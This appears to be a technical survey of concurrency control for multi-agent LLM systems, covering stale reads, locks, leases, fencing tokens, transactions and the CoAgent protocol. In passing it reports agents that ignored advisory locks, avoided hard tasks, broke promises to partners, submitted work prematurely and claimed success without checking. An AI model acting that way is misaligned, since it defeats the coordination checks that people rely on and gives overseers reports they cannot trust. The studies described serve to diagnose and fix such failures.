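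A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that other agents change a file at random moments, r times per minute on average. If an agent reads the file and writes something based on it T minutes later, the probability that the file has changed in between is

P = 1 − e^(−rT)

If the file changes once every ten minutes, r is 0.1. A program that writes five milliseconds after it reads then has a 0.0008% chance of using an outdated file. An agent that takes three minutes has a 26% chance, and one that takes half an hour has a 95% chance. If twice as many agents work on the file and r doubles, the three-minute agent's chance rises to 45%. A more capable model lowers this probability only if it finishes sooner or reads the file again before writing.

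But an outdated file doesn't always cause an error. As *CoAgent* (2026) points out, agents read widely, and most changes to what they have read don't affect their plans. For instance, if another agent appends a line to a log file, an agent that has already read the file can still follow its plan.

The rate of stale reads also depends on the work. Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o and counted the cases in which an agent wrote something based on a value that had since changed. The rates were 1%, 35% and 100% on three kinds of workload. Khan designed the first and last to produce extreme results, so the figures show how much the rate can vary but don't estimate how common stale reads are in practice.

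### The argument that communication failures are concurrency failures

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that researchers attribute to poor communication or coordination are concurrency failures. They limit the claim to systems in which agents read and change shared state during long periods of inference, including swarms working on a shared repository. They support the claim with figures from MAST and Silo-Bench, which tests whether agents can combine information spread among them.

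| Failure | Source | Rate | Cause according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent misalignment | MAST | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state |
| Premature submission | Silo-Bench | 37.2% | No barriers, which are points where agents must wait for each other |
| Consensus failure | Silo-Bench | 29.9% | Conflicting states at the same time |

The MAST figure matches a smaller sample of 210 traces, and the final version of MAST puts it at 32.3%. *CoAgent* cites the same category as more than a third of failures and says it includes agents that act on the same resource without knowing about each other.

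Yang and colleagues also set out the choices open to someone who builds concurrency control for agents. They judge each choice by its effect on task success, compatibility with different systems, speed and the cost of inference. These are the main ones:

| Level | Choice | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| System | How strictly to isolate agents | Weak isolation allows more parallel work but also more anomalies |
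| System | Lock first or check at the end | A lock makes others wait while a model thinks, and a failed check wastes the thinking |
| System | Size of a transaction | A single action leaves little time for conflicts but adds overhead, and a whole subtask is expensive to redo |
| System | What to lock | Locking files is simple, while locking functions allows more parallel work but needs more bookkeeping |
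| Infrastructure | How to use version control | A branch for each subtask protects unfinished work but requires merging |
| Infrastructure | Whether to save the model's internal state | Saved state makes it cheap to go back, if the software running the model supports it |
| Model | How to teach agents about conflicts | Training takes data and computing power, while prompts are cheap but unreliable |
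| Model | How to divide the task | Separate files reduce conflicts but take planning in advance |
| Model | What to tell an agent after a conflict | "Retry" is simple, while an explanation lets a capable model adapt |

Yang and colleagues derive these trade-offs from database theory and don't measure them. They also write that current benchmarks "cannot distinguish capability failures from concurrency failures". This criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own figures, which come from current benchmarks.

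### Would the same errors occur if the agents took turns?

If a failure would still happen with the same agents working one at a time, each starting from the latest state, then timing did not cause it.

Most of the systems behind MAST are conversations or pipelines, in which one agent speaks or finishes a stage before the next begins, so there are few chances for stale reads. Cemri and colleagues describe only one of the systems, HyperAgent, as asynchronous.

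The most common mode in the misalignment group, reasoning one way and acting another, can occur with only one agent. Sebin and colleagues labelled single-agent traces and found this mode in 31% of Gemini's and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The modes closest to a stale read, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, together make up 2.75% of the failures in MAST. Some timing errors could be counted under other modes, since an agent that redoes a teammate's finished work because its information is old would count as repeating steps. Even so, the misalignment figure is poor evidence for stale reads.

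The taxonomy is equally poor evidence that stale reads are rare. Khan argues that such taxonomies contain few concurrency failures because today's benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. Failures in systems whose agents take turns can't show what happens when a swarm of several hundred agents edits one repository.

The Silo-Bench figures have a different problem, which is that the benchmark already had barriers between rounds. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent part of a data set and asked all of them for an answer that depended on the whole, such as the largest number. Teams had between 2 and 100 agents, all running the same open-weight model, and each run had up to 100 rounds. Whatever an agent sent in one round became visible to the others at the start of the next, and every agent began a round with the same view of the communication so far.

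Agents still submitted answers too early. In one run, an agent that had to combine data from 100 agents submitted its answer after hearing from 28, although it could have waited for another round. Late messages don't explain this, and the agent would have faced the same decision if everyone had taken turns. The cause was bad judgment, but a stricter harness could still have prevented the error by refusing answers until all the data had arrived, a classical remedy in distributed systems. This remedy requires knowing in advance whose data an agent needs, which is easier for finding a maximum than for writing software.

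Premature submission or consensus failure occurred in 135 of the roughly 300 Silo-Bench runs that Liu and colleagues classified, or 45%. Half of the runs succeeded, so one or both problems could have occurred in as many as 91% of the failed runs. Yang and colleagues report 67.1% of failures because they add the two problems' rates together. Those rates are percentages of all classified runs, not just failures, and adding them counts 67 runs twice because they showed both problems. The 67.1% figure could therefore understate how common the problems are among failed runs, and it doesn't show what causes them.

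Liu and colleagues themselves blame the agents' reasoning. Three of them also co-wrote the position paper, which doesn't mention this explanation. In 28.6% of runs, at least one agent received all the data and still computed a wrong answer, for example 619 instead of 620, which supports their explanation. Consensus failures could also come from ordinary mistakes like this, because a run counted as one if a single agent gave a different answer. In one case, 97 of 100 agents agreed.

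Silo-Bench allowed one timing anomaly, the lost update. In some runs the agents shared files instead of sending messages, and when two agents wrote to the same file, the later write overwrote the earlier one. Teams with shared files usually did worse, and lost updates may be part of the reason, but Liu and colleagues didn't count them.

Agents can also disagree or reach false agreement without any race between writes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 debates in which agents exchanged answers in rounds and ended with a wrong one. Problems with reaching a decision, such as agreeing too soon, appeared in 83.4% of the debates, and failures to correct an earlier mistake in 94.9%. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while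 going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The agents used open-weight models, some of them small.

### Where timing does matter

Yang and colleagues' best evidence comes from experiments that changed how agents shared their work. They cite CAID, which gives each coding agent its own worktree and checks the results when it merges them. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for a team in one shared workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. Separating the agents recovered 7.8 of the 44.5 points that the shared-workspace team missed, or about a sixth. This is only a rough guide to the share of timing failures, because the checks at merging could also catch ordinary bugs, and separate worktrees leave stale reads possible.

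*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that each added a feature to the same codebase with one agent that added both. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Some of the gap could come from stale information, since the single agent always knew what it had already changed, while some messages between paired agents arrived too late to be useful. Agents also sent vague messages, broke promises and made wrong assumptions about their partner's plans. Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate, which suggests that overlapping edits were not the main obstacle.

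Newer models still submit work before they have everything they need. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The agents had separate files and acted for different people or organizations, so they resembled business partners more than a swarm. Lead agents often filed their final result before the agents they had asked for help replied, and this happened more in larger teams. Here timing is part of the cause, because a leader whose turn came only after everyone had answered could not have made this mistake. (Shekkizhar and colleagues describe which failures occur but don't give comparable rates.)

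### Timing, specification, checking and ability

The failures in these studies have four main kinds of cause, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | An agent calls a function that another has just renamed | Detecting the change before accepting the work |
| Specification | Two agents make different assumptions about an unclear requirement | Settling the requirement before they start |
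| Checking | An agent accepts a false report from a teammate | Running a test outside the agent's control |
| Model ability | An agent has all the data and adds it up wrongly | A better model or a calculating tool |

Making agents take turns doesn't settle an unclear requirement. If two agents have to round prices and nobody has specified the number of decimal places, the second may still round differently from the first. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often failed to contact a teammate who held a missing document unless the task description identified that teammate. In Silo-Bench, letting agents discuss strategy before they started work raised one model's success rate on the hardest tasks from 11.5% to 17.8%. The discussion improved their plan but didn't change how they shared state.

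Agents fail to check each other's claims even when the information is current. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test a teammate's factual claim. The checks that worked were automatic, such as a program that compared two results and rejected them when they differed. Sebin and colleagues likewise recommend preventing agents from ending a task without evidence from a tool.

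Model ability and system design are harder to separate. Sebin and colleagues report that better prompts raised performance by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes raised it by up to 53%. These changes included an extra agent that reminds the others of the current state and a program that determines when to stop. A model that loses track of its task may therefore do well in a harness that tracks the task for it.

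A single failure can also have more than one cause. The renamed function is a timing error, but compiling the merged code would usually reveal it within seconds. The error made by the two agents that removed each other's safety check is harder to catch, because the code still compiles and a test finds the problem only if it includes an invalid order.

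## Can agents share work through a common task list with locks?

The simplest way to keep two agents from doing the same job is a common task list. Each agent looks for a free task, writes its name next to it and starts work. But the list is shared state, so two agents can read it at the same moment, both see that task 12 is free, and both write their names. A lock prevents this. An agent that wants to change the list first takes the lock, and the others have to wait until that agent releases it.

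Ordinary programs in operating systems and databases have used locks this way for decades. Cursor and Anthropic have both described systems in which language models held the locks. Cursor's soon failed, while a different version at Anthropic lasted through a two-week project.

### Cursor's team of equals

In Cursor's first multi-agent design, all agents had the same role and coordinated through one shared file. An agent's cycle should have gone like this:

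1. Take the lock on the coordination file.
2. Read what the others are doing and choose a task.
3. Write the claim into the file and release the lock.
4. Do the work, then take the lock again to update the task's status.

The agents had to take and release the lock themselves. Lin reports that they held it too long or never released it, failed while holding it, and tried to take it when they already had it. The lock was advisory, meaning that it worked only if every agent respected it, and some agents changed the file without taking it. According to Lin, more prompting didn't help.

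Even when the agents used the lock correctly, twenty of them got only as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. This gives a rough estimate of how long they held the lock. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so if each agent holds it for a fraction f of its working cycle, a team of any size can finish at most 1/f times as much as one agent. If the limit is three, f is one third, and an agent that needs 30 minutes for a task would hold the lock for ten of them, although a program could write the claim in a few milliseconds. The estimate assumes that only waiting for the lock slowed the team down. An agent may have spent some of the ten minutes thinking about which task to choose, and some could come from locks that nobody released.

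Lin's team also gave agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, but they rarely used it. The team then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read the file freely and a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. This removed most of the waiting and was more robust. (Optimistic checks can cause a problem of their own when two agents keep invalidating each other's writes. STORM, a system that *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes, gives an agent whose write has failed a short reservation on the file, which is in effect a brief lock.)

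The agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes instead. None of them took responsibility for getting a feature to work from end to end, so the code kept changing without much progress. A lock can stop two agents from taking the same task, but it can't make any agent take a hard one. In Cursor's next designs, separate planning agents divided the work.

### Sixteen agents and a folder of claims

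Carlini's agents at Anthropic were equals too, with no leader. Each ran in its own container, which is an isolated environment. A short shell script started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, waited for it to end and started the next one, forever. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it was working on, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. (One agent did manage to end its loop, by accidentally killing the shell that ran it.)

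The slides from UT Austin write out the commands with which an agent pushed its claim file. For an agent called agent-7, they look roughly like this:

```
echo "agent-7" > current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt
git add current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt
git commit -m "claim parse_if_statement"
git pull
git push
```

If two agents do this at the same time, Git rejects the slower agent's push, and that agent has to pull again. If they claimed different tasks, the merge is clean and the next push goes through. If they claimed the same task, both created the same file with different contents, so Git reports a textual conflict. The slower agent finds the other's name in the file and picks another task. Without the names, the two files could be identical, and Git would merge them without a conflict, leaving both agents to treat the task as theirs.

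Carlini writes that merge conflicts were frequent when agents submitted their finished work, but that Claude could resolve them. Claiming a task therefore kept other agents from working on it, but not from editing the same files.

The project used nearly 2,000 sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. That comes to about $10 and 50 lines of finished compiler per session. If the loops ran around the clock for two weeks, the sixteen agents between them started a session about every ten minutes. Each session handled roughly one task, and a claim takes seconds, so two agents would rarely have tried to push claims at the same time.

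### When every agent meets the same bug

At first the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite, Redis or Lua.

Then the agents started on the Linux kernel and could no longer divide the work, because the kernel is one huge program that either builds and runs or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one. Better locking wouldn't have solved this, because once one agent had claimed the bug, the other fifteen would have had nothing to do.

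Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established C compiler that can already build the kernel. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. Suppose an agent's selection is files 1 to 4, and the resulting kernel crashes. The agent then recompiles files 1 and 2 with GCC. If the kernel still crashes, the agents' compiler must be mishandling file 3 or 4. If the kernel now runs, the bug involves file 1 or 2. Because each agent started from a different selection, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

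Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Carlini found them with delta debugging, which repeatedly shrinks a failing set until only the parts needed for the failure remain. All of this depended on a second compiler known to be correct, and few software projects have anything like it.

The finished compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, as well as PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and the game Doom. It also has serious limits:

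- It uses GCC for a small piece of 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors. The agents' own version of that piece came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a program that can run, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off.
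- New features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. Carlini added automatic tests to stop such commits but could not get much further with this model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Carlini's project shows that a swarm can work this way for two weeks. It doesn't show how much claiming tasks helped, because Carlini didn't also run the project with a single agent or without claims.

### Why did one scheme work better?

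| | Cursor's first design | Carlini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| What one lock covers | The whole coordination file | One named task |
| What other agents do meanwhile | Wait | Pick another task |
| What prevents a double claim | Each agent's correct use of the lock | Git, which rejects the second push |
| Who releases the lock | The agent | The agent |
| Effect of a forgotten release | Nobody can properly update the list | One task stays taken |

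How much each lock covered probably made a large difference. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock, so one slow holder delayed the whole team. Each of Carlini's locks covered only one task, so an agent could hold one for hours without making the others wait. Agents in both systems had to remember to release their locks, but forgetting did much less harm in Carlini's.

The other likely reason is that a program checked each claim, so the check did not depend on the model's memory. A Cursor agent that forgot the lock could still write to the file, whereas a Claude agent that forgot to look for rival claims learned about them when Git rejected its push. But Git could not stop an agent from working on a task without claiming it, or from resolving a conflict over a claim in its own favour.

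Both explanations are inferences from two uncontrolled cases that also differed in other ways. Cursor had by then moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while Carlini used Claude. Cursor's agents were building a web browser. Carlini's had large test suites that gave them a supply of clearly defined problems, which may also be why Carlini doesn't report the timid choices that Lin saw. Carlini gives no figure for time lost to coordination, so those agents could have lost substantial time too. Newer models may also be better at handling locks.

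A more controlled comparison exists, but its agents were simple programs instead of language models. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated up to 32 agents that chose from a pool of abstract tasks under three sets of rules. These are the results with 32 agents:

| Rules | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
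| Locks only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

Locks alone helped much less than one might expect, because they only stopped two agents from working on a task at the same time. Once the first agent had finished and released the lock, another could take the same task and repeat it. The zero in the last row follows almost automatically from the rule that agents skip tasks marked as finished, and the other numbers depend on how Sarkar set up the pool, so none of these results can be used to predict what real agents would do. But the simulation shows that a task list needs to record finished work as well as current claims.

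Carlini's agents deleted their claims when they were done, so the others had to tell from the code, tests and progress notes which tasks were finished. The UT Austin slides suggest a version for a single computer that keeps a record of finished tasks. An agent claims a task by creating a folder, which the operating system lets only one agent do, then moves the folder to a directory called "done" when the task is finished. But the sample code doesn't check that directory before making a new claim, so without another check an agent could repeat a finished task.

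### Leases and fencing tokens

An agent that crashes while holding an ordinary lock never releases it. The classical remedy is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent. If a Cursor agent had crashed while holding a ten-minute lease on the coordination file, the others could have continued within ten minutes.

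But a lease can also expire while its holder is still working. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains why this is dangerous. A program can pause for minutes while the system cleans up its memory, and a network can deliver a message late (at GitHub, some once arrived about 90 seconds late). When the program resumes, it may go on writing even though another program now holds the lock. Checking the time just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the pause can come between the check and the write.

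The solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up every time somebody acquires the lock. The holder sends its token with every write, and the storage rejects a write whose token is lower than one it has already seen. Kleppmann's example uses the tokens 33 and 34, and with two coding agents it could go like this:

1. At 10:00, agent A claims the task of fixing a date parser. It gets a ten-minute lease and token 33.
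2. A starts a test run that takes 14 minutes, and nothing renews the lease in the meantime.
3. At 10:10 the lease expires. Agent B claims the task and gets token 34.
4. At 10:12, B submits its fix with token 34. The program that guards the shared branch accepts it and remembers the number 34.
5. At 10:14, A's tests finish, and A submits its own fix with token 33. The program rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

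Without the tokens, A's late write could replace B's fix. etcd, a data store many computer clusters use for coordination, comes with two small programs that reproduce this failure and its solution. The tokens' protection depends on the timing in step 4. If A had submitted at 10:11, the guard would not yet have received token 34 and would have accepted A's fix, even though B already owned the task.

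*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a stricter rule for agents, in which only the current owner's number is valid, even if that owner hasn't written anything. The check should happen at the shared branch. A scheduler that checks A's claim before handing out the work can't prevent the error, because the claim is still valid at that time. B's fix still has to pass its tests, since a valid number doesn't show that the work is good. Jarmak adds that a small group of agents needs only one reliable database to store these numbers.

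Git by itself doesn't provide fencing. Its rejection of outdated pushes looks similar, but Git checks whether an agent's copy includes the latest commits and has no record of who owns the task. In the example, Git would reject A's push at 10:14 because B had pushed first. A could then pull, merge its own fix with B's and push again, and Git would accept the result.

### How long should a lease last?

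Locks that expire are harder to use with agents than with ordinary programs because inference is slow. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that wants to change a shared document gets a lock for 30 seconds by default. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the system goes back to the last saved version, so it can discard a good change just because the model was still generating text. The same problem occurs in data processing. *Accelerated Dataflow* (2026) notes that machine-learning jobs can look stuck when they are only slow, which causes the system to cancel half-finished work and restart it.

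*Token Coherence* gives no formula for how often this would happen, because that depends on how the models' response times vary. As a rough illustration, suppose that the times follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The probability that a change takes longer than a lease of length L is then

P = e^(−L/m)

If changes take 20 seconds on average, a 30-second lease would expire during 22% of them, and a two-minute lease during 0.25%. But a longer lease makes other agents wait longer after a crash. For tasks that take hours, like many of Carlini's, the lease has to be renewable.

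The harness can renew an agent's lease automatically while the agent's process is running, so the model doesn't have to remember to. This works well for crashes, because the renewals stop when the process does. But the harness would also keep renewing the lease of an agent that is running but stuck. To avoid that, renewal would have to depend on some sign of progress, such as a new commit or another passing test.

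### Do current products use these methods?

Agent teams in Claude Code share a common task list with locks. According to their documentation, they use neither leases nor fencing tokens. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and agents can't claim it until the tasks it depends on are completed. Because the harness handles the lock, a slow agent doesn't block the whole list.

An agent still has to mark each task as completed. Anthropic lists it as a known limitation that agents sometimes fail to do this, which blocks every task that depends on the unmarked one. It advises the user to check whether the work is done and then change the status by hand, or to have the lead agent remind the teammate. A lease could put such a task back on the list automatically, but if the work was already finished, another agent might repeat it.

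The lock also covers only the claim on a task, not the code. Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes, and recommends giving each teammate different files.

Many teams now run without the list. According to Anthropic's reference page, only Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models have the tools for using it by default. Newer models get them in background and cloud sessions, or if the user turns them on. Otherwise, their teams coordinate through messages. Anthropic's explanation is that newer models can keep track of multi-step work without a written checklist, and that the tools take up space in the context. That explains why a single agent might not need the list, but one agent's memory of its own plan doesn't prevent another agent from choosing the same task.

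Some research prototypes go further. Sarkar's system, grite, stores leases in Git, but they are advisory, so an agent can ignore them. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system with both leases and fencing tokens. Before an agent starts, it declares which parts of the code it will change, and a program decides whether its plan is compatible with the other agents' plans. As the agent works, a second program rejects any edit outside the declared area.

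Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues' benchmark of paired features. Agents working in parallel without the system succeeded on two pairs. With the strictest version of the system they succeeded on all six, but only because it made them take turns every time. With a more flexible version, which let half of the pairs start in parallel, they succeeded on three of the six. Agents who always took turns without the system succeeded on four, two fewer than with the strictest version, although neither arrangement involved parallel work. Because the results differed that much and each arrangement was run only once, the test shows that the mechanism works but not that it improves results.

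Whether a product needs fencing depends on what happens when a lock fails. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, which prevent duplicate work, from locks for correctness, which prevent damage. A claim on a coding task is usually a lock for efficiency. If it fails, two agents fix the same bug and the extra tokens cost money, but merging and testing can catch many of the resulting problems. Carlini's text files are good enough for this purpose, and so is a task list without leases if a person is there to unblock it.

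Locks for correctness matter more when agents share something they can't copy, a distinction that *TraceFix* (2026) makes. Worktrees remove the need to share code files, but nothing similar exists for a laboratory instrument or a server that deploys a program to its users. If an agent deploys an old version after its lease on that server expires, no later merge can undo the effect on the people who were using the program. The server itself should therefore check a fencing token before it accepts the command.

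## Can database transactions protect the state that agents share?

A fencing token protects one resource from one late command, but many tasks depend on several resources at once. An agent may read five settings, change two of them, and need the other three to stay unchanged until it finishes. Databases handle such cases with transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that take effect as if nothing else were happening. If a bank's computer crashes after withdrawing money from one account but before depositing it in another, the database undoes the withdrawal.

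Several groups have tested transactions with agents, and their recommendations differ. In one set of experiments, the standard methods eliminated nearly all the speedup from running agents in parallel, while in another they usually added little overhead. The difference comes mostly from how much work an agent does between checks and how often the agents' work conflicts.

### What serializability requires

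Transactions usually run at the same time. The result counts as correct if the run is serializable, meaning that running the transactions one at a time in some order could have produced the same result. To test this, database researchers draw an arrow from transaction X to transaction Y whenever X has to come first, which is when Y read a value that X had written, Y overwrote X's value, or X read a value that Y later changed. If the arrows form no loop, some order respects all of them, and the run is serializable.

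The two agents that each removed a duplicate check on incoming orders produce a loop. The agent editing api.py read worker.py before the other agent changed it, so the api.py agent has to come before the worker.py agent. But the worker.py agent also read api.py before that file changed, so it has to come before the api.py agent.

Two-phase locking, which Kapali Eswaran and colleagues described in 1976, prevents loops by making transactions wait. A transaction takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it writes. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents any other transaction from locking it. Once a transaction releases a lock, it can't take another. It usually releases all its locks at once when it commits, which means making its changes final.

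Locking can cause deadlock. In the order-check example, both agents hold read locks on both files, and each waits for the other to release its locks before it can write. The database has to choose one agent's transaction, undo it and start it again.

Optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor tried after its locks failed, goes back to a 1981 paper by H. T. Kung and John Robinson. A database that uses it keeps a transaction's writes in a private buffer until the transaction is ready to commit. If anything the transaction read has changed by then, the database discards the writes and restarts the transaction. The agent that finishes second would start again and find that its check is the only one left.

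Many databases offer a weaker guarantee, snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads the database as it was when the transaction began, and the database rejects a commit only if another transaction has meanwhile written to the same item. Reads never wait, but write skew can still happen, because two agents that write to different files can both commit. Serializable snapshot isolation prevents this by also checking what each transaction read.

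### What these methods assume

All of these methods come from systems in which a transaction takes milliseconds. With agents, a lock makes other agents wait while a model runs, and a failed check wastes the model's work, as Yang and colleagues warned.

*CoAgent*, by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, adds that wide reading, such as searching a whole repository, makes both problems worse. The earlier formula for one outdated file, with r changes per minute and T minutes of work, extends to an agent that has read n files. The probability that at least one of them has changed by the end is

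P = 1 − e^(−nrT)

and the agent needs e^(nrT) attempts on average before one goes through. If a task takes ten minutes and each file changes once every 100 minutes, an agent that has read one file fails 10% of the time. With ten files it fails 63% of the time and needs 2.7 attempts, and with thirty files it needs 20. Under two-phase locking, the agent with thirty files would instead keep everybody else from changing any of them for ten minutes.

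When several agents try to change the same data at once, optimistic concurrency control lets one commit and rejects the others. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had agents using GPT-4o-mini change the same customer's order. Optimistic control rejected an average of three commits per run with four agents and seven with eight.

The classical methods also require a system that can hold back a write or undo it. That works for files, but an agent repairing a running cluster of servers has to change the cluster itself and see what happens.

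### Two correct agents and one wrong result

CoAgent's developers measured an example on a cluster run by Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. Each program, or deployment, runs from an image, which is a packaged version of its software. Somebody has rolled out a bad image to several deployments, and agent A has to find and repair all of them. Agent B has to prepare a canary of a program called geo. A canary is a trial copy that will later receive a small share of real traffic, and this one has to use the same image as geo.

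1. A lists the deployments and finds three with the bad image: geo, profile and reservation.
2. B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one.
3. B creates the canary with that image. The canary has no running copies yet, so it causes no alarm.
4. A puts the correct image on the three deployments in its list.
5. Both agents report success.

The canary now has the bad image and will start serving users at the next release. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had finished before A started, A would have found and repaired all four bad deployments. The arrows form a loop because A made its list before B added the canary, and B read geo's image before A changed it.

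Giving each agent separate resources to change would not have helped, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The developers argue that a stronger model wouldn't have acted differently either. This slightly overstates the case, because A's final check did list the canary, and A decided that it wasn't part of the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the image. But B could also have created the canary just after that check, when A would no longer have seen it.

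### Notify the agent instead of stopping it

CoAgent's protocol, MTPO (Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order), relies on an ability that ordinary transactions lack. A language model can often tell whether a change matters to its plan, and it can repair part of its work. The protocol goes like this:

1. Before the agents start, the harness numbers them. The final result has to match what they would have produced one after another in that order.
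2. When an agent reads something, it sees the changes that lower-numbered agents have made so far, but not those of higher-numbered agents. For files, the harness does this by keeping old versions.
3. An agent's writes take effect immediately.
4. If an agent changes something that a higher-numbered agent has already read, the harness puts a notice with the new value into the higher-numbered agent's context before its next step.
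5. The notified agent decides whether the change affects its plan. If so, it redoes only the actions that depended on the old value.
6. If a write arrives after a higher-numbered agent has already written to the same object, the harness undoes the higher-numbered agent's write and restores the right order. This step needs no judgment from a model.

In the canary task, A was number 1 and B was number 2. A's repair of geo triggered a notice to B, which read the image again and saw that only one canary setting was wrong. B corrected it with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. If the numbers had been reversed, A would have received a notice about the new canary and could have repaired it as a fourth deployment.

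Notices go only from lower-numbered agents to higher-numbered ones because otherwise the agents might never finish. Suppose x and y are both 8, the first agent has to set x to half of y, and the second has to set y to half of x. Both write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on forever. If only the second agent receives notices, x stays at 4, the second agent corrects y to 2, and both stop. Running the first agent and then the second would give the same result.

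### Undoing what an agent has done

Undoing a write in step 6 requires an inverse operation. This idea comes from sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for transactions that run too long to hold locks throughout. A saga splits the long transaction into short ones, each with a compensating action that undoes it. If a travel booking reserves a hotel but then fails to reserve a flight, the system cancels the hotel.

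CoAgent prepares the inverse of a write before running it, because the write may destroy the information needed to undo it. To delete a database, for example, the tool first saves a copy of the contents, then deletes the database, and keeps a script that can restore it. The copy stays until the agent commits.

Compensation is a new action that can fail or may leave some effects in place. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a system can remove a draft, but deleting the record of a delivered message doesn't take the message back. Outside services often provide few ways to recover. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), an agent that starts expensive servers by mistake usually has only a compensating request and an identifier that keeps the service from carrying out the same request twice.

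The safest way to handle emails and payments is to hold them back. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a workflow failed or became invalid and an email should not have gone out. With compensation alone, 400 of the emails went out, but none did with Atomix, which releases such actions only when the whole transaction is final. Atomix works only if somebody labels each tool correctly. When the researchers labelled the email tool as reversible, 300 emails went out. CoAgent also delays irreversible actions, in its case until every lower-numbered agent has committed.

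### What the guarantee assumes about the model

CoAgent's developers sketch a proof that the final state matches the order fixed at launch. The proof has three conditions:

- Each agent would complete its task correctly if it ran alone.
- Each agent acts only through tools that declare what they read and write, and it takes in every notice before its next action.
- A notified agent correctly judges which parts of its plan the change affects, and repairs exactly those parts.

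The last condition has no counterpart in a database. If the agent wrongly dismisses a notice, the proof no longer applies, and the result can be wrong without any error message. Agents made this mistake in five of 100 trials in the developers' tests. The developers used DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, and expect stronger models to make the mistake less often.

The condition about tools is hard to meet with coding agents, which do much of their work through a command line. A single command can read or change almost anything. CoAgent therefore gives its workers no free command line. A separate agent, which can read the system but not change it, builds new tools for them on request. Over 71 cluster-repair tasks, it built 25 tools, and the worker solved 63 tasks compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. (This gain came from better tools rather than from concurrency control,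 because each task had only one worker.)

A program can also determine whether a change matters if somebody writes down the conditions in advance. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent waiting for approval to refund £80, with a limit of £100. If the limit falls to £90 during the wait, the refund can go ahead. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the refund, the system has to stop it. A version check would treat all these changes the same way.

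*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on sixteen kinds of operation in a real database. Checking version numbers blocked 80% of the harmless changes, while checking explicit conditions blocked none. Both methods stopped every unsafe write that the conditions covered. But the explicit conditions missed all five dangers that the researchers added and nobody had written down. A model might recognize such dangers, but it might also dismiss ones that people had foreseen.

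The tests also show that the harness, rather than the agent, should keep track of version numbers. When the agent had to state which version it had read, it sometimes gave the wrong number, and unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the harness recorded the number.

### Results on ten conflicting tasks

CoAgent's evaluation uses five office tasks and five cluster tasks from existing benchmarks, each paired with a second task written to conflict with it. Every pair ran ten times under each method. The last column shows one run of the canary task.

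| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Problems | Canary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 1 | None from concurrency | 50.2 seconds, correct |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | Only 13% of trials ended correctly | 31.8 seconds, wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 seconds, correct |
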